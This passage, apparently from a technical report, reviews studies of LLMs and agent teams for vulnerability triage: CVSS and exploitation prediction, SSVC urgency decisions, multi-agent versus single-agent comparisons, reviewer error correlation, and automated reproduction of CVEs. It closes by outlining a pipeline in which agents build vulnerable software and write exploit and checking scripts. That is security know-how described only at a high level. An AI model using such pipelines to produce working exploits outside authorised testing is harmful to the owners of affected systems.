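The two tests used different CVEs and different labels, so the table does not prove that the small model is better. BERT-small does worst on privileges required. GPT-5 does worst on availability impact and second worst on privileges required. On attack complexity, GPT-5 beats the fixed answer by less than one point.

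Average accuracy per metric also makes the model look better than it is, because a CVSS score depends on all eight metrics. If errors were independent, the probability that BERT-small gets every metric right would be 0.93 × 0.94 × 0.83 × 0.93 × 0.93 × 0.86 × 0.86 × 0.87, or about 40%. The averages alone are consistent with anything from 15%, if no CVE had more than one error, to 83%, if all the errors fell on CVEs where the model also misjudged the privileges required.

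Dixit, Dong and Li (2026), in *Predicting CVSS and CWE from CVE Descriptions with Fine-Tuned Small Language Models*, fine-tuned Phi-3.5-mini, an LLM small enough to run on a laptop, and counted how often it got all eight metrics right. In a sample of 2,000 CVEs, it got 87.5% of the individual metrics right and all eight right for 48.0% of the CVEs. If the errors were independent, it would have got all eight right for only about 34%, so the errors cluster, presumably because a vague description leaves several metrics in doubt at once. On the full test set of 36,325 CVEs, the model got all eight right for 48.8%, made one error for 25.5%, and made two or more for the rest.

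They trained on CVEs from 2022 and 2023 and tested on CVEs from 2024. This is a harder and more realistic test than a random split, because the NVD contains many near-identical descriptions published weeks or months apart, and a random split puts some of them in both the training and test sets. Arifin and colleagues removed near-duplicates before splitting their data, but they do not describe a split by date.

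One wrong metric can change a CVSS score substantially. With scope unchanged and the other six metrics at their worst values, the score is 9.8 if the attacker needs no privileges and 7.2 if the attacker needs high privileges. The fine-tuned model leaned towards the worst case, scoring 20.0% of the CVEs at 9.8, compared with 10.5% in the NVD. It rated 7,568 CVEs as Critical, against 4,800 in the NVD, and fewer than half of its Critical ratings matched the NVD's. It identified 77% of the flaws that the NVD rates Critical but only 11% of the few rated Low, and its scores for the Low flaws were off by 2.9 points on average. Dixit and colleagues advise checking a CVE before a predicted 9.8 moves it to the front of the queue.

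Their comparisons also show that much of this performance comes from training on NVD records. Phi-3.5-mini without the extra training got 60.5% of the metrics right and the full set right for 2.4% of the CVEs. A much older technique, a classifier that only weighs words and word pairs, got 86.5% and 42.2%. All the experiments with such classifiers took nine minutes of computing, while fine-tuning the LLM took two and a half hours. A team that needs provisional scores for thousands of unscored CVEs could reasonably start with the faster classifier.

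The untrained model was also bad at arithmetic. When it wrote both the eight metrics and the final score, the two agreed in only 3.4% of cases. Computing the score in ordinary code raised the share of CVEs in the right severity category from 20.8% to 43.5%, although the average error in the score grew from 1.58 to 2.08 points. Code makes the score consistent with the metrics, but errors in the metrics still affect the score.

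### Weak models and missing information

When a model gets a metric wrong, it may have misread the description, or the description may not contain the answer. A better model would help only in the first case.

Dixit and colleagues give two examples in which the vulnerability description seems to be the problem. For CVE-2024-0003, NIST decided that the attack required high privileges, apparently because the description mentions an "administrative service". The model gave more weight to the words "malicious user", assumed that the attack required no privileges, and predicted a score of 9.8 instead of 7.2. For CVE-2024-0008, NIST decided that the attack required user interaction, which makes the score 8.8. The description mentions no user, so the model again predicted 9.8. In both cases the model got the other seven metrics right, and its reading of the description was defensible.

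The shortest descriptions are the hardest to rate. The one for CVE-2024-0057 consists of the names of some Microsoft products and the words "Security Feature Bypass Vulnerability". The fine-tuned model chose the right severity category 61.7% of the time for descriptions in the shortest quarter (under about 194 characters), compared with about 74% for those in the longer half. Jafarikhah and colleagues found no strong correlation between length and accuracy, but they measured a linear correlation. In Dixit and colleagues' data, the benefit of length levels off after the second quarter, a pattern that a linear measure can easily miss, so both results may be right.

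The six LLMs also tended to fail on the same CVEs. All six misjudged the availability impact of the same 28.7% of CVEs. Jafarikhah and colleagues then trained classifiers to combine the six answers, and the best combination raised average accuracy from 78.55% to 79.54%. If the models' mistakes had been unrelated, combining their answers should have helped much more. Jafarikhah and colleagues conclude that better descriptions matter more than better classifiers. That is plausible, but the models may also share misconceptions because they learned from similar text, and some of the labels may be wrong. GPT-4o mentioned missing details when asked to explain some of its mistakes, but a model's account of its own errors is weak evidence about what caused them.

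Part of the gap between GPT-5 and the trained models may come from the trained models' familiarity with how one agency scores vulnerabilities. When a description does not mention privileges, NIST's analysts still have to choose a value. A model trained on about 40,000 of their decisions can learn what they usually choose, whereas GPT-5 was given two examples. The labels used with GPT-5 also came from the public CVE List, where many different numbering authorities enter scores, so there was no single set of habits to learn.

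People disagree about these metrics, both with each other and with their own earlier ratings. Jafarikhah and colleagues cite a study by Wunder and colleagues in which 68% of participants changed their CVSS ratings when they assessed the same vulnerabilities again. Attack vector and privileges required were especially prone to error. A model with perfect agreement would therefore be reproducing one analyst's reading on one occasion. How models compare with analysts under the same conditions is unknown. Ullah and colleagues found that none of the 23 studies made this comparison with the analysts' decisions as the outcome.

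Whether extra information helps depends on what it is. Jafarikhah and colleagues added the type of weakness and the list of affected products to the prompt for 1,000 CVEs and saw no real improvement. Adding the CVE number produced a large improvement because the models could recall the published metrics, but a new CVE has none to recall. Agents that search the web create a similar problem for testers. An agent may find the missing detail in the supplier's advisory, as intended, but it may also find the official score there, in which case a test on old CVEs measures how well it looks things up.

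An experiment on early reports separates the effect of the model from that of its input more clearly. Ma, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Towards Early Warning of Real-World Vulnerabilities*, collected issue-tracker posts and similar texts written before the flaws had CVE numbers. A BERT model trained on NVD descriptions had an average error of 0.89 points on NVD text and 1.31 points on these early reports. The reports are long, messy and incomplete, but a system that Ma and colleagues built for them reduced the error to 0.72 on 851 test cases. The reports therefore contained a good deal of information that the first model could not use. The new system first removes irrelevant sentences. An LLM then predicts the four ease-of-attack metrics, for which the evidence tends to be scattered, and a small trained classifier predicts scope and the three impact metrics.

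These early estimates came 38 days before the official score on average, with a range of 21 to 60 days. Ma and colleagues also tested how well the system picks out security reports, using a set with 38 ordinary reports for every security report. It caught practically all the security reports with a precision of 98%, so it let through roughly one ordinary report in 2,000. However, every report in the scoring test belongs to a flaw that later received a CVE number, so the test does not cover the reports of invented vulnerabilities that maintainers increasingly receive.

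GPT-5, a 2025 model, is the newest general-purpose LLM in these severity tests. A 2026 model would probably make fewer reading and arithmetic mistakes. But without the advisory or the code, it would be no better than GPT-5 at determining whether exploiting CVE-2024-0008 requires user interaction. To separate the effect of a newer model from that of more information, researchers could give an old and a new model the same recent CVEs, once with the description alone and once with the patch and advisory, after removing any published score.

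### Likelihood of exploitation

A CVSS score does not include the probability of exploitation. Empirical Security's *Benchmarking LLMs on the Vulnerability Prioritization Task* tested whether GPT-4o mini, Claude 3.7 and Gemini 2.5 could estimate it for 50,000 CVEs. For each CVE, a simple agent fetched the entry from CIRCL's public database, put it in the prompt, and asked the model for the probability of exploitation within 30 days.

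The firm then ranked the CVEs by each set of scores and measured what share of the exploited flaws a team would cover by fixing the top 10%. The share was about 20% for GPT-4o mini and Claude 3.7, about 35% for Gemini 2.5, and 80% for EPSS. This measure is recall, which the field calls coverage. Precision is called efficiency, for example in *Vulnerability Management Chaining* (2025).

To convert these percentages into numbers of flaws, suppose there are 50,000 CVEs, attackers exploit 5% of them (the base rate in the earlier example), and the team can fix 5,000.

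| CVEs ranked by | Coverage | Exploited flaws fixed, out of 2,500 | Efficiency |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chance | 10% | 250 | 5% |
| GPT-4o mini or Claude 3.7 | about 20% | 500 | 10% |
| Gemini 2.5 | about 35% | 875 | 18% |
| EPSS | about 80% | 2,000 | 40% |

Two of the LLMs did about twice as well as chance, and EPSS did eight times as well. The efficiency figures are only illustrative, because Empirical Security chose its sample by EPSS score and exploitation activity, so its share of exploited flaws may differ from the share among all CVEs.

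The gap probably comes mainly from the evidence available to each method. A CVE entry describes a flaw but usually includes little about current attacks. EPSS uses the vendor, the age of the flaw, keywords in the description, CVSS metrics, online mentions and public attack code, according to *Conflicting Scores, Confusing Signals* (2025). *Vulnerability Management Chaining* adds signals from commercial and open-source threat intelligence feeds. EPSS also uses past exploitation to learn how much weight to give each signal. Empirical Security found that the LLMs' efficiency dropped sharply beyond about 15% coverage, and suggests that they had by then run out of CVEs with publicly known exploitation.

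The LLMs also returned only a few distinct values. If a model gives the same probability to 9,000 CVEs and the team can fix 5,000, the scores do not help the team choose which ones to fix. EPSS scores take more distinct values and are calibrated, so attackers are expected to exploit about one in ten of the flaws scored at 10%. A team can therefore estimate how many exploited flaws it will miss if it fixes only those above a given score.

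Empirical Security has an interest in the outcome. It offers its own prediction model, which covered 95% of the exploited flaws in the same test, and its co-founder Jay Jacobs is one of the researchers behind EPSS. But the firm has published the agent and the scores, so others can check the result. Only seven of the 23 studies in Ullah and colleagues' review share any code, data or prompts. The firm's interest matters most for the 95% figure. It matters less for the gap between EPSS and the LLMs, which is large and is to be expected when only EPSS has data on attacks.

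The firm's argument about cost is weaker. Scoring the 50,000 CVEs with the three models cost $2,400. The firm multiplies this by five to cover 250,000 CVEs and by 24 to update the scores hourly, which gives $288,000 a day. Hourly updates are an odd choice, since EPSS itself updates once a day. Daily updates would cost $12,000 with all three models, or about $4,000 with one. At the test's cost of about 1.6 cents per CVE per model, a team could rescore 5,000 open findings with one model for around $80 a day. That is affordable, but teams have little reason to pay it because EPSS is free and much more accurate.

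An agent in a pipeline should therefore look up EPSS and KEV instead of estimating the probability of exploitation itself. A CVE published an hour ago may be an exception, because nobody has discussed it or released attack code yet and EPSS also has little data on it. Empirical Security's results pool new and old CVEs, so they do not show whether this exception holds. Ullah and colleagues describe a study by Iannone and colleagues that used only information available at disclosure. They note that this restriction makes a prediction more useful in practice but makes it harder to score well.

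Better labels are hard to find. *Ties at the Top* (2026), a comparison of CVSS with EPSS, uses later KEV listings as its record of exploitation, but notes that a listing's date does not show when attacks began. A correct forecast of attacks in March can look wrong if the vulnerability was not listed until June.

### Urgency

The SSVC study by Al Haddad and colleagues comes closer to testing a whole triage decision. They gave 384 CVEs to GPT-4o mini, Claude 3 Haiku, Gemini 1.5 Flash and DeepSeek R1, using twelve styles of prompt. They repeated every query three times for each of three invented organisations, for a total of 165,888 queries. The models answered the four SSVC questions separately, and ordinary code then ran the answers through the decision tree.

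Gemini achieved the best F1 score for exploitation, 0.79, when its prompt included worked examples of step-by-step reasoning. The best scores for the other questions were 0.66 for automation, 0.65 for technical impact and 0.43 for mission. Worked examples greatly improved some models' scores. On exploitation, for instance, GPT-4o mini scored 0.16 with plain instructions and 0.63 with the examples. The examples may mainly have taught it what CISA means by its categories, such as "public PoC" for published attack code and "active" for real attacks.

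LLMs did best on exploitation here but badly on it in Empirical Security's test. The two tests posed different questions. SSVC's exploitation rating covers what has already happened, and the prompts could include the evidence. A model given a KEV entry, for example, only has to read it. *A Temporal Paradox in Software Vulnerability Prioritization*, a follow-up study by Al Haddad, Ikram and colleagues, lists the material for its own 384 CVEs, which comes from the same collection of databases. Twenty of them had a KEV entry, and eight had an entry in Exploit-DB, a public archive of attack code.

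The results were poor once the code had combined the four answers. Each row of the table covers the three organisations, all prompt styles and all repeats, which comes to 41,472 decisions per model. "No decision" mostly means that the model answered "unknown" to at least one question, which the prompts encouraged when information was insufficient.

| Model | Correct | Too urgent | Not urgent enough | No decision |
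|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 1.5 Flash | 54% | 19% | 12% | 16% |
| GPT-4o mini | 28% | 43% | 5% | 24% |
| DeepSeek R1 | 21% | 29% | 2% | 47% |
| Claude 3 Haiku | 19% | 64% | 2% | 15% |

All four models overstated urgency more often than they understated it. A program that always answered Track would have been right 79% of the time, far more often than any of the models, though it would never have escalated anything. In the power plant scenario, agreement corrected for chance was close to zero (Cohen's kappa of 0.06 to 0.10). Occasionally spotting an urgent flaw raises kappa more than it raises plain accuracy.

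Claude 3 Haiku's errors show how CISA's decision tree can magnify wrong answers. The tree leads to Act only if attackers are already exploiting the flaw and the mission value is at least medium. Claude's answers led to Act in 62% of the leisure centre's cases, when none should have. In those cases it must have reported attacks, nearly all of them imaginary, and overrated the importance of a small-town leisure centre. Because the model answered each question separately instead of returning only a decision, an analyst reviewing the result could see both mistakes.

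### The question that CISA leaves blank

CISA's Vulnrichment dataset supplied the labels for every question except mission. For mission, Al Haddad and colleagues rated the leisure centre low, the supermarket chain medium and the power company high. Their published counts give the following numbers of correct decisions for the same 384 CVEs.

| Correct decision | Leisure centre | Supermarket chain | Power company |
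|---|---|---|---|
| Act | 0 | 8 | 16 |
| Attend | 12 | 8 | 44 |
| Track* | 0 | 13 | 136 |
| Track | 369 | 352 | 185 |
| Not available | 3 | 3 | 3 |

The flaws are the same in every column, but 184 of the 384, almost half, no longer count as Track when the organisation is a power company instead of a leisure centre. A triage system that has only public data cannot tell which column applies, however good its model. This result comes from the labels and the tree, so it does not depend on how old the models are.

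The prompt described the organisation, but the models made little use of this information. Track was the correct decision in 96% of cases for the leisure centre and 48% for the power company, while Gemini chose it in 65% and 60% respectively. Claude recommended Act in about 62% of cases for each of the three organisations.

The low scores on the mission question are partly due to the test's design. Al Haddad and colleagues gave each organisation a single value for all 384 CVEs. At a real power company, a flaw in the turbine controls and a flaw in the canteen's menu display should get different answers. A model that rated the second flaw as low would be marked wrong, although an engineer might agree with it. The model would need to know which system has the flaw and what that system does, and a one-sentence description of the company does not include that.

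The other labels are also open to question. Al Haddad and colleagues point out in the follow-up that Vulnrichment gives CVE-2019-2861 an exploitation value of "none", although Exploit-DB has an entry for it. A model that read the entry and correctly answered "public PoC" would be marked wrong.

The follow-up also tested whether the models were relying on memory. It compared 192 CVEs from before the training cutoffs of three of the models with 192 from after them. If the models had memorised the answers, they should have done worse on the newer CVEs, but they did slightly better, with an average F1 of 0.44 against 0.39. The difference was not significant at the usual 5% level (p = 0.075), and the p-value is hard to interpret because the 144 scores in each average come from the same three models and the same 192 CVEs, so they are not independent. Al Haddad and colleagues suggest that older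 CVEs appear in the training data in several outdated and conflicting versions, which may confuse the models. This remains a guess, since nobody outside the companies can inspect the training data.

All the models in the SSVC study date from 2024 or January 2025, and all except DeepSeek R1 were budget versions chosen for their low cost. Their error rates are therefore a poor guide to how a 2026 model would answer the exploitation, automation and technical impact questions. For the mission question, storing the answer in advance is more promising than using a better model. An organisation can decide once what each of its systems is for and how much harm a failure would cause, and record this in its inventory. Ordinary code can then pass the recorded value, rather than a model's guess, to the decision tree.

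## Tests of several agents against one

Tests of single judgements don't show whether dividing the work among several agents improves triage. Researchers have to compare the multi-agent system with a single agent that has the same model, tools, evidence and computing budget, because a difference in any of these could explain a difference in results. Few published comparisons keep all four equal. AgenticVM, which uses BERT-small to predict CVSS metrics, is a useful first case because its published counts show where its main result comes from.

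### AgenticVM's 98% cut

Arifin and colleagues report that AgenticVM reduced 3,983 alerts to 82. The alerts came from a scan of Train Ticket, an open-source demonstration application built from many small services. The alerts passed through six components, which the researchers all call agents.

| Agent | Job | Method |
|---|---|---|
| Detection | Reads scanner reports | Ordinary code, with an LLM for unusual formats |
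| Assessment | Checks that each flaw is relevant | Fixed rules |
| Prediction | Fills in missing CVSS metrics | BERT-small |
| Integration | Merges the results into one record | Fixed rules |
| Prioritisation | Drops scores below 7.0 and sorts the rest into severity bands | Fixed rules |
| Recommendation | Writes advice on fixing the flaw | LLM |

Only the detection and recommendation agents use an LLM in this description, although the experimental settings also list an LLM for assessment. The LLM was GPT-4o mini.

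Removing duplicates accounted for nearly all of the reduction in alerts. The 3,983 alerts concerned only 155 different CVEs, so keeping one alert per CVE cuts the list by 96%. The assessment agent kept all 155. Every one already had a score in the NVD, so the prediction agent had no scores to predict. The prioritisation agent then dropped the 73 CVEs that scored below 7.0, which left 82.

A short script could do the same by reading the CVE number in each alert, discarding repeats, looking up the NVD's score and dropping everything below 7.0. Based on the published counts, it would return the same 82 CVEs. The analysts' work shrinks by less than 98%, because each CVE appeared in about 26 alerts on average, and a fix may have to reach every service that raised an alert for it.

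AgenticVM can show an analyst that a flaw is in KEV, but this does not affect the ranking. Because the threshold is fixed, a flaw that attackers are already using drops out of the queue if it scores 6.5. Four of the 82 recommendations for Train Ticket came from CISA, presumably because those flaws were in KEV, and the system gave them no priority over the other 78.

Arifin and colleagues compared AgenticVM with a single LLM that parsed the reports, scored the flaws and wrote the advice in one process. The single LLM left 2,847 items, while AgenticVM left 82. It also counted 3,210 unique CVEs where AgenticVM found 155, so it mostly failed to remove duplicates. The single LLM had to do work that AgenticVM does with code. A single LLM with tools for removing duplicates and looking up scores would be a fairer comparison, and it would probably also have reached 82. Arifin and colleagues call their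 comparison lightweight and do not claim that it covers all the alternatives.

### What removing each agent changed

A shorter queue is useful only if it contains the right flaws. Arifin and colleagues compared AgenticVM's decisions with the correct triage decisions for another application, a demonstration shop called Online Boutique. They then removed one agent at a time and repeated the test.

| Version | CVEs in the queue | Accuracy | F1 |
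|---|---|---|---|
| Full system | 6 | 0.297 | 0.461 |
| No prediction agent | 4 | 0.254 | 0.398 |
| No assessment agent | 9 | 0.287 | 0.446 |
| No prioritisation agent | 9 | 0.287 | 0.446 |
| No recommendation agent | 6 | 0.287 | 0.446 |

An accuracy of 0.30 is so low that, if each decision were a plain yes or no, doing the opposite of what AgenticVM advised would be right 70% of the time. The measure may give no credit for findings that the system correctly left out. In that case, F1 would equal 2a ÷ (1 + a), where a is the accuracy, and an accuracy of 0.297 would give 0.458, close to the published 0.461. Only about 30% of the findings in either the system's queue or the correct queue would then be in both. Arifin and colleagues advise using the figures only to compare versions of the system.

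Measuring what each agent contributes is difficult. Separately removing three agents produced scores identical to four decimal places, although the queues held nine, nine and six CVEs. The recommendation agent only writes advice, so removing it should not have changed the triage score. Five reruns of the full system gave an average accuracy of 0.289 with a standard deviation of 0.015, so a drop of 0.01 is within normal variation between runs.

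The one larger drop followed the removal of the prediction agent, but it conflicts with another part of the paper, where a scan of Online Boutique yields 118 findings and 34 unique CVEs. All of those CVEs have official scores, so removing the agent should have had no effect. For the same application, the removal test and the comparison with a single LLM start from 32 findings and nine unique CVEs. The paper does not explain the difference, but the smaller set may have included CVEs without scores.

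The reruns also found 8.8 unique CVEs on average, with a standard deviation of 0.4. Those figures would result if four runs found nine CVEs and one found eight, whereas a script would count nine every time.

### Giving one agent the same budget

Several agents usually use more computing than one. Anthropic, which develops the Claude models, says in its guide *Building multi-agent systems* that they use three to ten times as many tokens (the pieces of text a model processes) for equivalent tasks. The agents load the same material more than once, send each other messages and summarise their results for the next agent. A multi-agent system that beats one agent may therefore do so only because it used more computing.

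Tran and Kiela (2026), in *Single-Agent LLMs Outperform Multi-Agent Systems on Multi-Hop Reasoning*, controlled for this by giving both designs the same number of tokens for reasoning. They also offer a theoretical reason to expect a single agent to do well. Let Y be the correct answer, C all the material available to one agent, and M the messages that agents in a team write from that material. Then

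I(Y; C) ≥ I(Y; M),

where I measures how much one thing reveals about another. A summary cannot contain more information about the answer than the material it summarises. In the NumPy case, if the agent that reads the CVE record leaves out the note that the developers dispute the flaw, an agent that sees only the summary cannot recover it.

The inequality assumes that a single agent uses its whole context well, which becomes less likely as the context grows longer and noisier. Tran and Kiela therefore expect teams to catch up when one agent can no longer handle its context.

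The experiment tested four models and five kinds of team on questions that require linking several facts. With 500 reasoning tokens, a single agent answered 39.0% of questions correctly on average. Two agents that debated reached 38.0%, a chain of agents that passed results forward reached 37.6%, and agents that worked on separate subtasks reached 34.2%. With 100 tokens, the debating agents reached 37.0% and the single agent 29.0%, but the models barely reason with so few tokens.

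Gemini 2.5 Pro was a partial exception. On one set of questions with a budget of 500 tokens, the chain and the debate both scored 66%, against 60% for the single agent. Tran and Kiela found that Gemini's visible reasoning in a single call used much less than the budget, while a team makes several calls and so produces more reasoning with the same budget setting.

These were general-knowledge questions, so the result only partly applies to triage. One agent can check a version number, which needs little material. Searching a project as large as those in VEX-Bench is closer to the case where a separate agent for the code should help.

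The search for new vulnerabilities in code is easier to divide among agents, because one agent's mistake does not affect another agent's file. Anthropic's *Patterns and problems in emerging multiagent systems* (2026) describes a test in which 45 agents with a shared forum searched 15 open-source projects and reviewed each other's findings. A separate arbiter agent decided which findings were new and valid. With Claude Mythos Preview, this group found 266 vulnerabilities using 27 million tokens. Agents that worked independently on assigned pieces of code found 21 using 6.5 million.

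Per token, the coordinated group found about three times as many vulnerabilities as the independent agents. But roughly half of its findings were outside the core code, and Anthropic had restricted the independent agents to that code. Within the core, Anthropic considers the two methods comparable per token. Much of the gain may therefore have come from letting agents choose where to look, which a single agent could also do. Only 12 vulnerabilities were found by both methods, so a team with the budget for both would find more by running both.

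### Separating discovery from validation

Many designs divide the work by having some agents raise suspicions and others try to refute them. VulAgent, which Wang, Li and colleagues (2026), in *VulAgent*, presented at a computational linguistics conference, applies this to the question of whether a piece of code contains a vulnerability. It works in four steps:

1. Several specialised agents mark operations that could be dangerous, such as copying text into a buffer. They report freely, because later steps remove the mistakes.
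2. Another agent turns each suspicion into a hypothesis with two parts, the conditions that an attack needs and the path by which an attacker's input would reach the operation.
3. A validator checks the conditions against the surrounding code. If the hypothesis needs an overlong input and the calling function rejects anything over 256 characters, the validator discards it.
4. A final validator looks for protections along the path.

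Wang and colleagues used GPT-4o to compare several agents with a single agent on 435 pairs of functions from real projects. Each pair has a vulnerable function and its fixed version, so guessing gives 50% accuracy.

| Method | Both versions judged correctly | False-alarm rate | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| One prompt, step-by-step reasoning | 9.2% | 30.8% | 51.7% |
| VulTrial, agents in courtroom roles | 18.6% | 52.6% | 53.4% |
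| VulAgent | 26.6% | 36.7% | 58.6% |
| VulAgent without the final validator | 15.6% | 65.0% | 51.8% |

VulAgent did best, but removing its final validator took away nearly all of its advantage. It also generated about 7,000 output tokens per function over nearly nine calls to the model, more than twice as many as VulTrial. The researchers did not test a single agent with as many tokens and calls.

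A further experiment on a smaller set comes closer to isolating the value of validation. Every method was told which type of weakness to look for and received the same surrounding code, so the methods differed mainly in how they checked the suspicion. The published percentages correspond to these counts for 83 pairs:

| Method | Vulnerable functions found, of 83 | False alarms, of 83 | Correct decisions, of 166 |
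|---|---|---|---|
| One direct prompt | 61 | 41 | 103 |
| VulTrial | 48 | 33 | 98 |
| VulAgent | 36 | 17 | 102 |

Compared with the direct prompt, VulAgent's validators removed 24 false alarms but missed 25 more real flaws, so overall accuracy was practically the same. The validators made the system more cautious about reporting flaws, and a stricter single prompt might have had the same effect for much less money.

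VulAgent's caution still has some value when real flaws are rare. If 5% of functions were vulnerable, its precision would be about 10%, compared with about 7% for the direct prompt. Neither is good enough for daily use, though GPT-4o is an old model and newer ones find vulnerabilities far better. A maintainer overwhelmed by false reports might accept more missed flaws in exchange for fewer false reports, but a security team deciding whether to close an alert might not, because nobody is likely to look at a closed alert again.

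### When a second opinion helps

A reviewer agent catches an error only if it does not make the same one. Suppose two checks each give the wrong yes-or-no answer with probability p, and their errors have correlation r, which is 0 if the errors are independent and 1 if the checks always fail together. The probability that both are wrong is the product p × p plus the covariance of the errors. The covariance is r times p(1 − p), so:

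probability that both are wrong = p² + r·p(1 − p)

If an agent and its reviewer are each wrong in 20% of cases and their errors are independent, both are wrong in 4% of cases. If their errors have a correlation of 0.5, both are wrong in 12% of cases (0.04 + 0.5 × 0.16), so the reviewer misses 60% of the first agent's mistakes.

*Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* (Kohli, 2026) measured r, the correlation between two models' errors, for nine models from seven model families. The models decided, for example, whether one sentence follows from another, and Kohli compared their answers with the majority view of 100 people. The correlation averaged 0.39 and ranged from 0.16 to 0.60. The table applies the average to checks with an error rate of 20%.

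| Correlation r | Both checks wrong | The checks disagree |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 4% | 32% |
| 0.39 | 10% | 20% |
| 0.5 | 12% | 16% |
| 1 | 20% | 0% |

The last column shows what a reviewer offers in practice. When two equally good checks disagree, each is right half the time, so letting the reviewer overrule the first agent does not improve accuracy on average. Sending the disagreements to a more reliable check, such as an analyst or a test, does. With r = 0.5, an analyst who resolves every disagreement correctly would look at 16% of cases and reduce the error rate from 20% to 12%.

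Adding reviewers helps little if they make the same errors. With an average correlation r, k votes are equivalent to about k ÷ (1 + (k − 1)r) independent ones. For Kohli's nine models that comes to 2.2, and adding more similar models could not raise it above 2.6. The nine together were right 72.0% of the time, and the best one alone 71.8%. When all nine gave the same answer, they were wrong 9.1% of the time, whereas independent voters of the same quality would almost never all be wrong together. Kohli's questions concern language, on which people also disagree, so r may differ for triage.

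### Making reviewers err differently

What the reviewer is given to read affects r. A reviewer that reads the first agent's reasoning may simply follow it. Tsegai, Kantchelian and colleagues (2026) tested this in *From Investigation Failures to Reliable SOC Agents* on 1,247 alerts about possible network attacks, 225 of which came from real attack activity. These alerts are not CVE findings, but the decision to dismiss or escalate is similar. When a model reviewed its own decisions in the same context, it corrected 16 wrong decisions and changed 79 right ones to wrong. When it also wrote and answered its own checking questions, it corrected 25 and changed 132 to wrong.

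Tsegai and colleagues then built a system in which one agent must commit to a proposed decision, another tries to refute it in a separate context, and a judge weighs both against the stored evidence. The judge corrected 31 wrong proposals and changed no correct ones to wrong ones. The system missed 3.1% of the attack alerts, whereas the best of the five other designs missed 40.4%. It sent 18.4% of all alerts to analysts, while the others sent at most 14.0%.

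Two features of the test make this result look better than it is. The researchers designed the system after studying the other designs' errors on the same alerts, and 220 of the 225 attack alerts came from two detection rules that never fired on harmless activity in the sample. Anyone who knew this could have escalated only those two rules' alerts and reached an F1 of 0.989, above the new system's 0.958. The evidence against reviewing in the same context is stronger, because it doesn't depend on the new design.

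A model can judge its own work poorly even in a separate context. Galea Curmi and Wilde (2026), in *How Much Does the Harness Matter, and for Whom?*, had 24 configurations of models and tools search a production codebase for flaws and then re-check their findings in a new session. The models explicitly rejected 1,232 of their own reports. Later review, which included a working demonstration for some findings, judged 680 of these to be real. Many of the 680 duplicated findings that the model had kept, but the re-check still discarded about one in ten of the distinct real defects that each configuration had found. It also removed 541 false reports that maintainers would otherwise have had to read.

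Using a different model can also lower r. In the same study, no configuration found more than 160 of the 265 confirmed security flaws in two runs, and 38 flaws were found by only one model. *Refute-or-Promote* (Agarwal, 2026) describes a month of vulnerability hunting in which reviewers from one model family approved 19 proposed fixes to a file-system library. A critic from another family found errors in three of them.

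The benefit of using several agents may shrink as models improve. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) found that errors are more strongly correlated between accurate models and between models from the same developer. A team that picks the two best models may therefore get less independent errors than it would from a weaker pair.

Different models can also fail together because they receive the same bad evidence. *Trusting the Tool* (2026) tested how well eleven model configurations from four vendors judged code with the help of a static-analysis tool, which examines code without running it. When the tool wrongly declared code safe, the models' verdicts tended to move towards "safe". The models disputed the tool's false alarms more often. A reviewer from another vendor would offer limited protection against missed vulnerabilities if it read the same tool output.

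In an extreme case from Agarwal's campaign, ten dedicated reviewer agents unanimously confirmed a nonexistent flaw in OpenSSL, a widely used encryption library. They concluded that the library's response to a forged message would reveal whether the message's padding (filler with a fixed format) was valid, which would let an attacker decrypt data step by step. All ten assumed that valid padding always yields the real key. For forged messages it yields a wrong key, so decryption fails in the same way as with invalid padding. An agent with a fresh context compiled OpenSSL and tested it, and the responses were identical whether or not the padding was valid.

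Unanimous rejection can also be wrong. Agarwal's reviewers all dismissed a flaw in lcms2, a colour-management library, because they thought an attack would need a 174-megabyte file. Another agent, told to look for ways to make the attack work, found one that needed 4.8 kilobytes, and the flaw is now CVE-2026-41254. These cases show how agreement can mislead, but we can't use them to estimate how often it does, because Agarwal worked alone, revised the method during the campaign and did not remove individual mechanisms to measure their effect.

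For triage, this suggests giving the reviewer another source rather than another prompt. In the NumPy case, a second model that read the same CVE record would probably accept the same wrong version range, but a reviewer that had to find the change that fixed the vulnerability would come across version 1.22.0.

### Facts that only one agent holds

When agents collect different evidence, they also have to share it and give it the right weight. Anthropic tested this with groups of four agents that chose between two options in scenarios such as hiring or buying property. The facts all four knew favoured the wrong option, but each agent also had facts the others lacked, and those together pointed to the right one. The agents discussed the choice and then voted.

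Over 400 episodes per model, groups of the strongest model, Claude Mythos 5, chose correctly about 85% of the time. Groups of the other Claude models were right in 17 to 36% of episodes, below the 50% expected from guessing, because the shared facts led them to the wrong answer. A single agent with all the facts was right nearly every time, so the failures came from how the groups exchanged and weighed information rather than from the difficulty of the choice.

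Agents built on the same model also tend to make the same choices without discussion. In another of Anthropic's experiments, 18 of 30 agents that started at the same time gave their branches of a software project the same name. A vote among such agents can look like independent confirmation when it mostly repeats one model's first guess.

A triage team of agents could fail in the same way over NumPy. An agent that found the fix in the changelog would have to persuade three others whose databases all list the same wrong version range. A shared record makes this less likely because a single agent sees every fact with its source and decides without a vote.

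## Reproducing a vulnerability as evidence

Running a program gives a different kind of evidence from reading its code, which is why one test of OpenSSL could overturn the verdict of ten reviewer agents. To run such a test, an agent has to build the affected version, send it the input that is supposed to trigger the flaw, and observe what happens.

*Ulysses* (Oke, Kotalwar and colleagues, 2026) describes a written finding as a hypothesis and a working demonstration as the strongest evidence for it. From a sample of the advisories that GitHub reviewed and published in May 2026, it estimates that roughly half had no such demonstration. One reason is that reproducing a vulnerability can take a lot of work. *NICE* (Nguyen, Levillain and colleagues, 2026) cites an earlier study in which analysts spent over 3,600 hours on 368 memory flaws, about ten hours each, and reproduced only 54.9% of them.

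### From a CVE number to a tested demonstration

CVE-GENIE, the system described in *From CVE Entries to Verifiable Exploits*, starts from a CVE number and works in four stages:

1. Ordinary code finds the project's repository, downloads the latest affected version, and collects the CVE description, the patch and any advisories. An LLM condenses these into a summary for the later agents.
2. An agent that can only read files works out which services and settings the project needs, and what a finished setup should look like. Another agent then builds it.
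3. An agent writes a script that triggers the flaw and runs it against the build. If the advisory includes a proof of concept (code or input that triggers the flaw), the agent starts from that.
4. An agent writes a separate checking program. This runs the script unchanged and prints an agreed string, called a flag, only if the flaw had its expected effect.

Critic agents inspect the work of the last three stages and either accept it or send it back with comments. Ordinary code also runs the checking program to confirm that it prints the flag. If everything passes, CVE-GENIE saves a copy of the virtual machine with both scripts so others can rerun the test.

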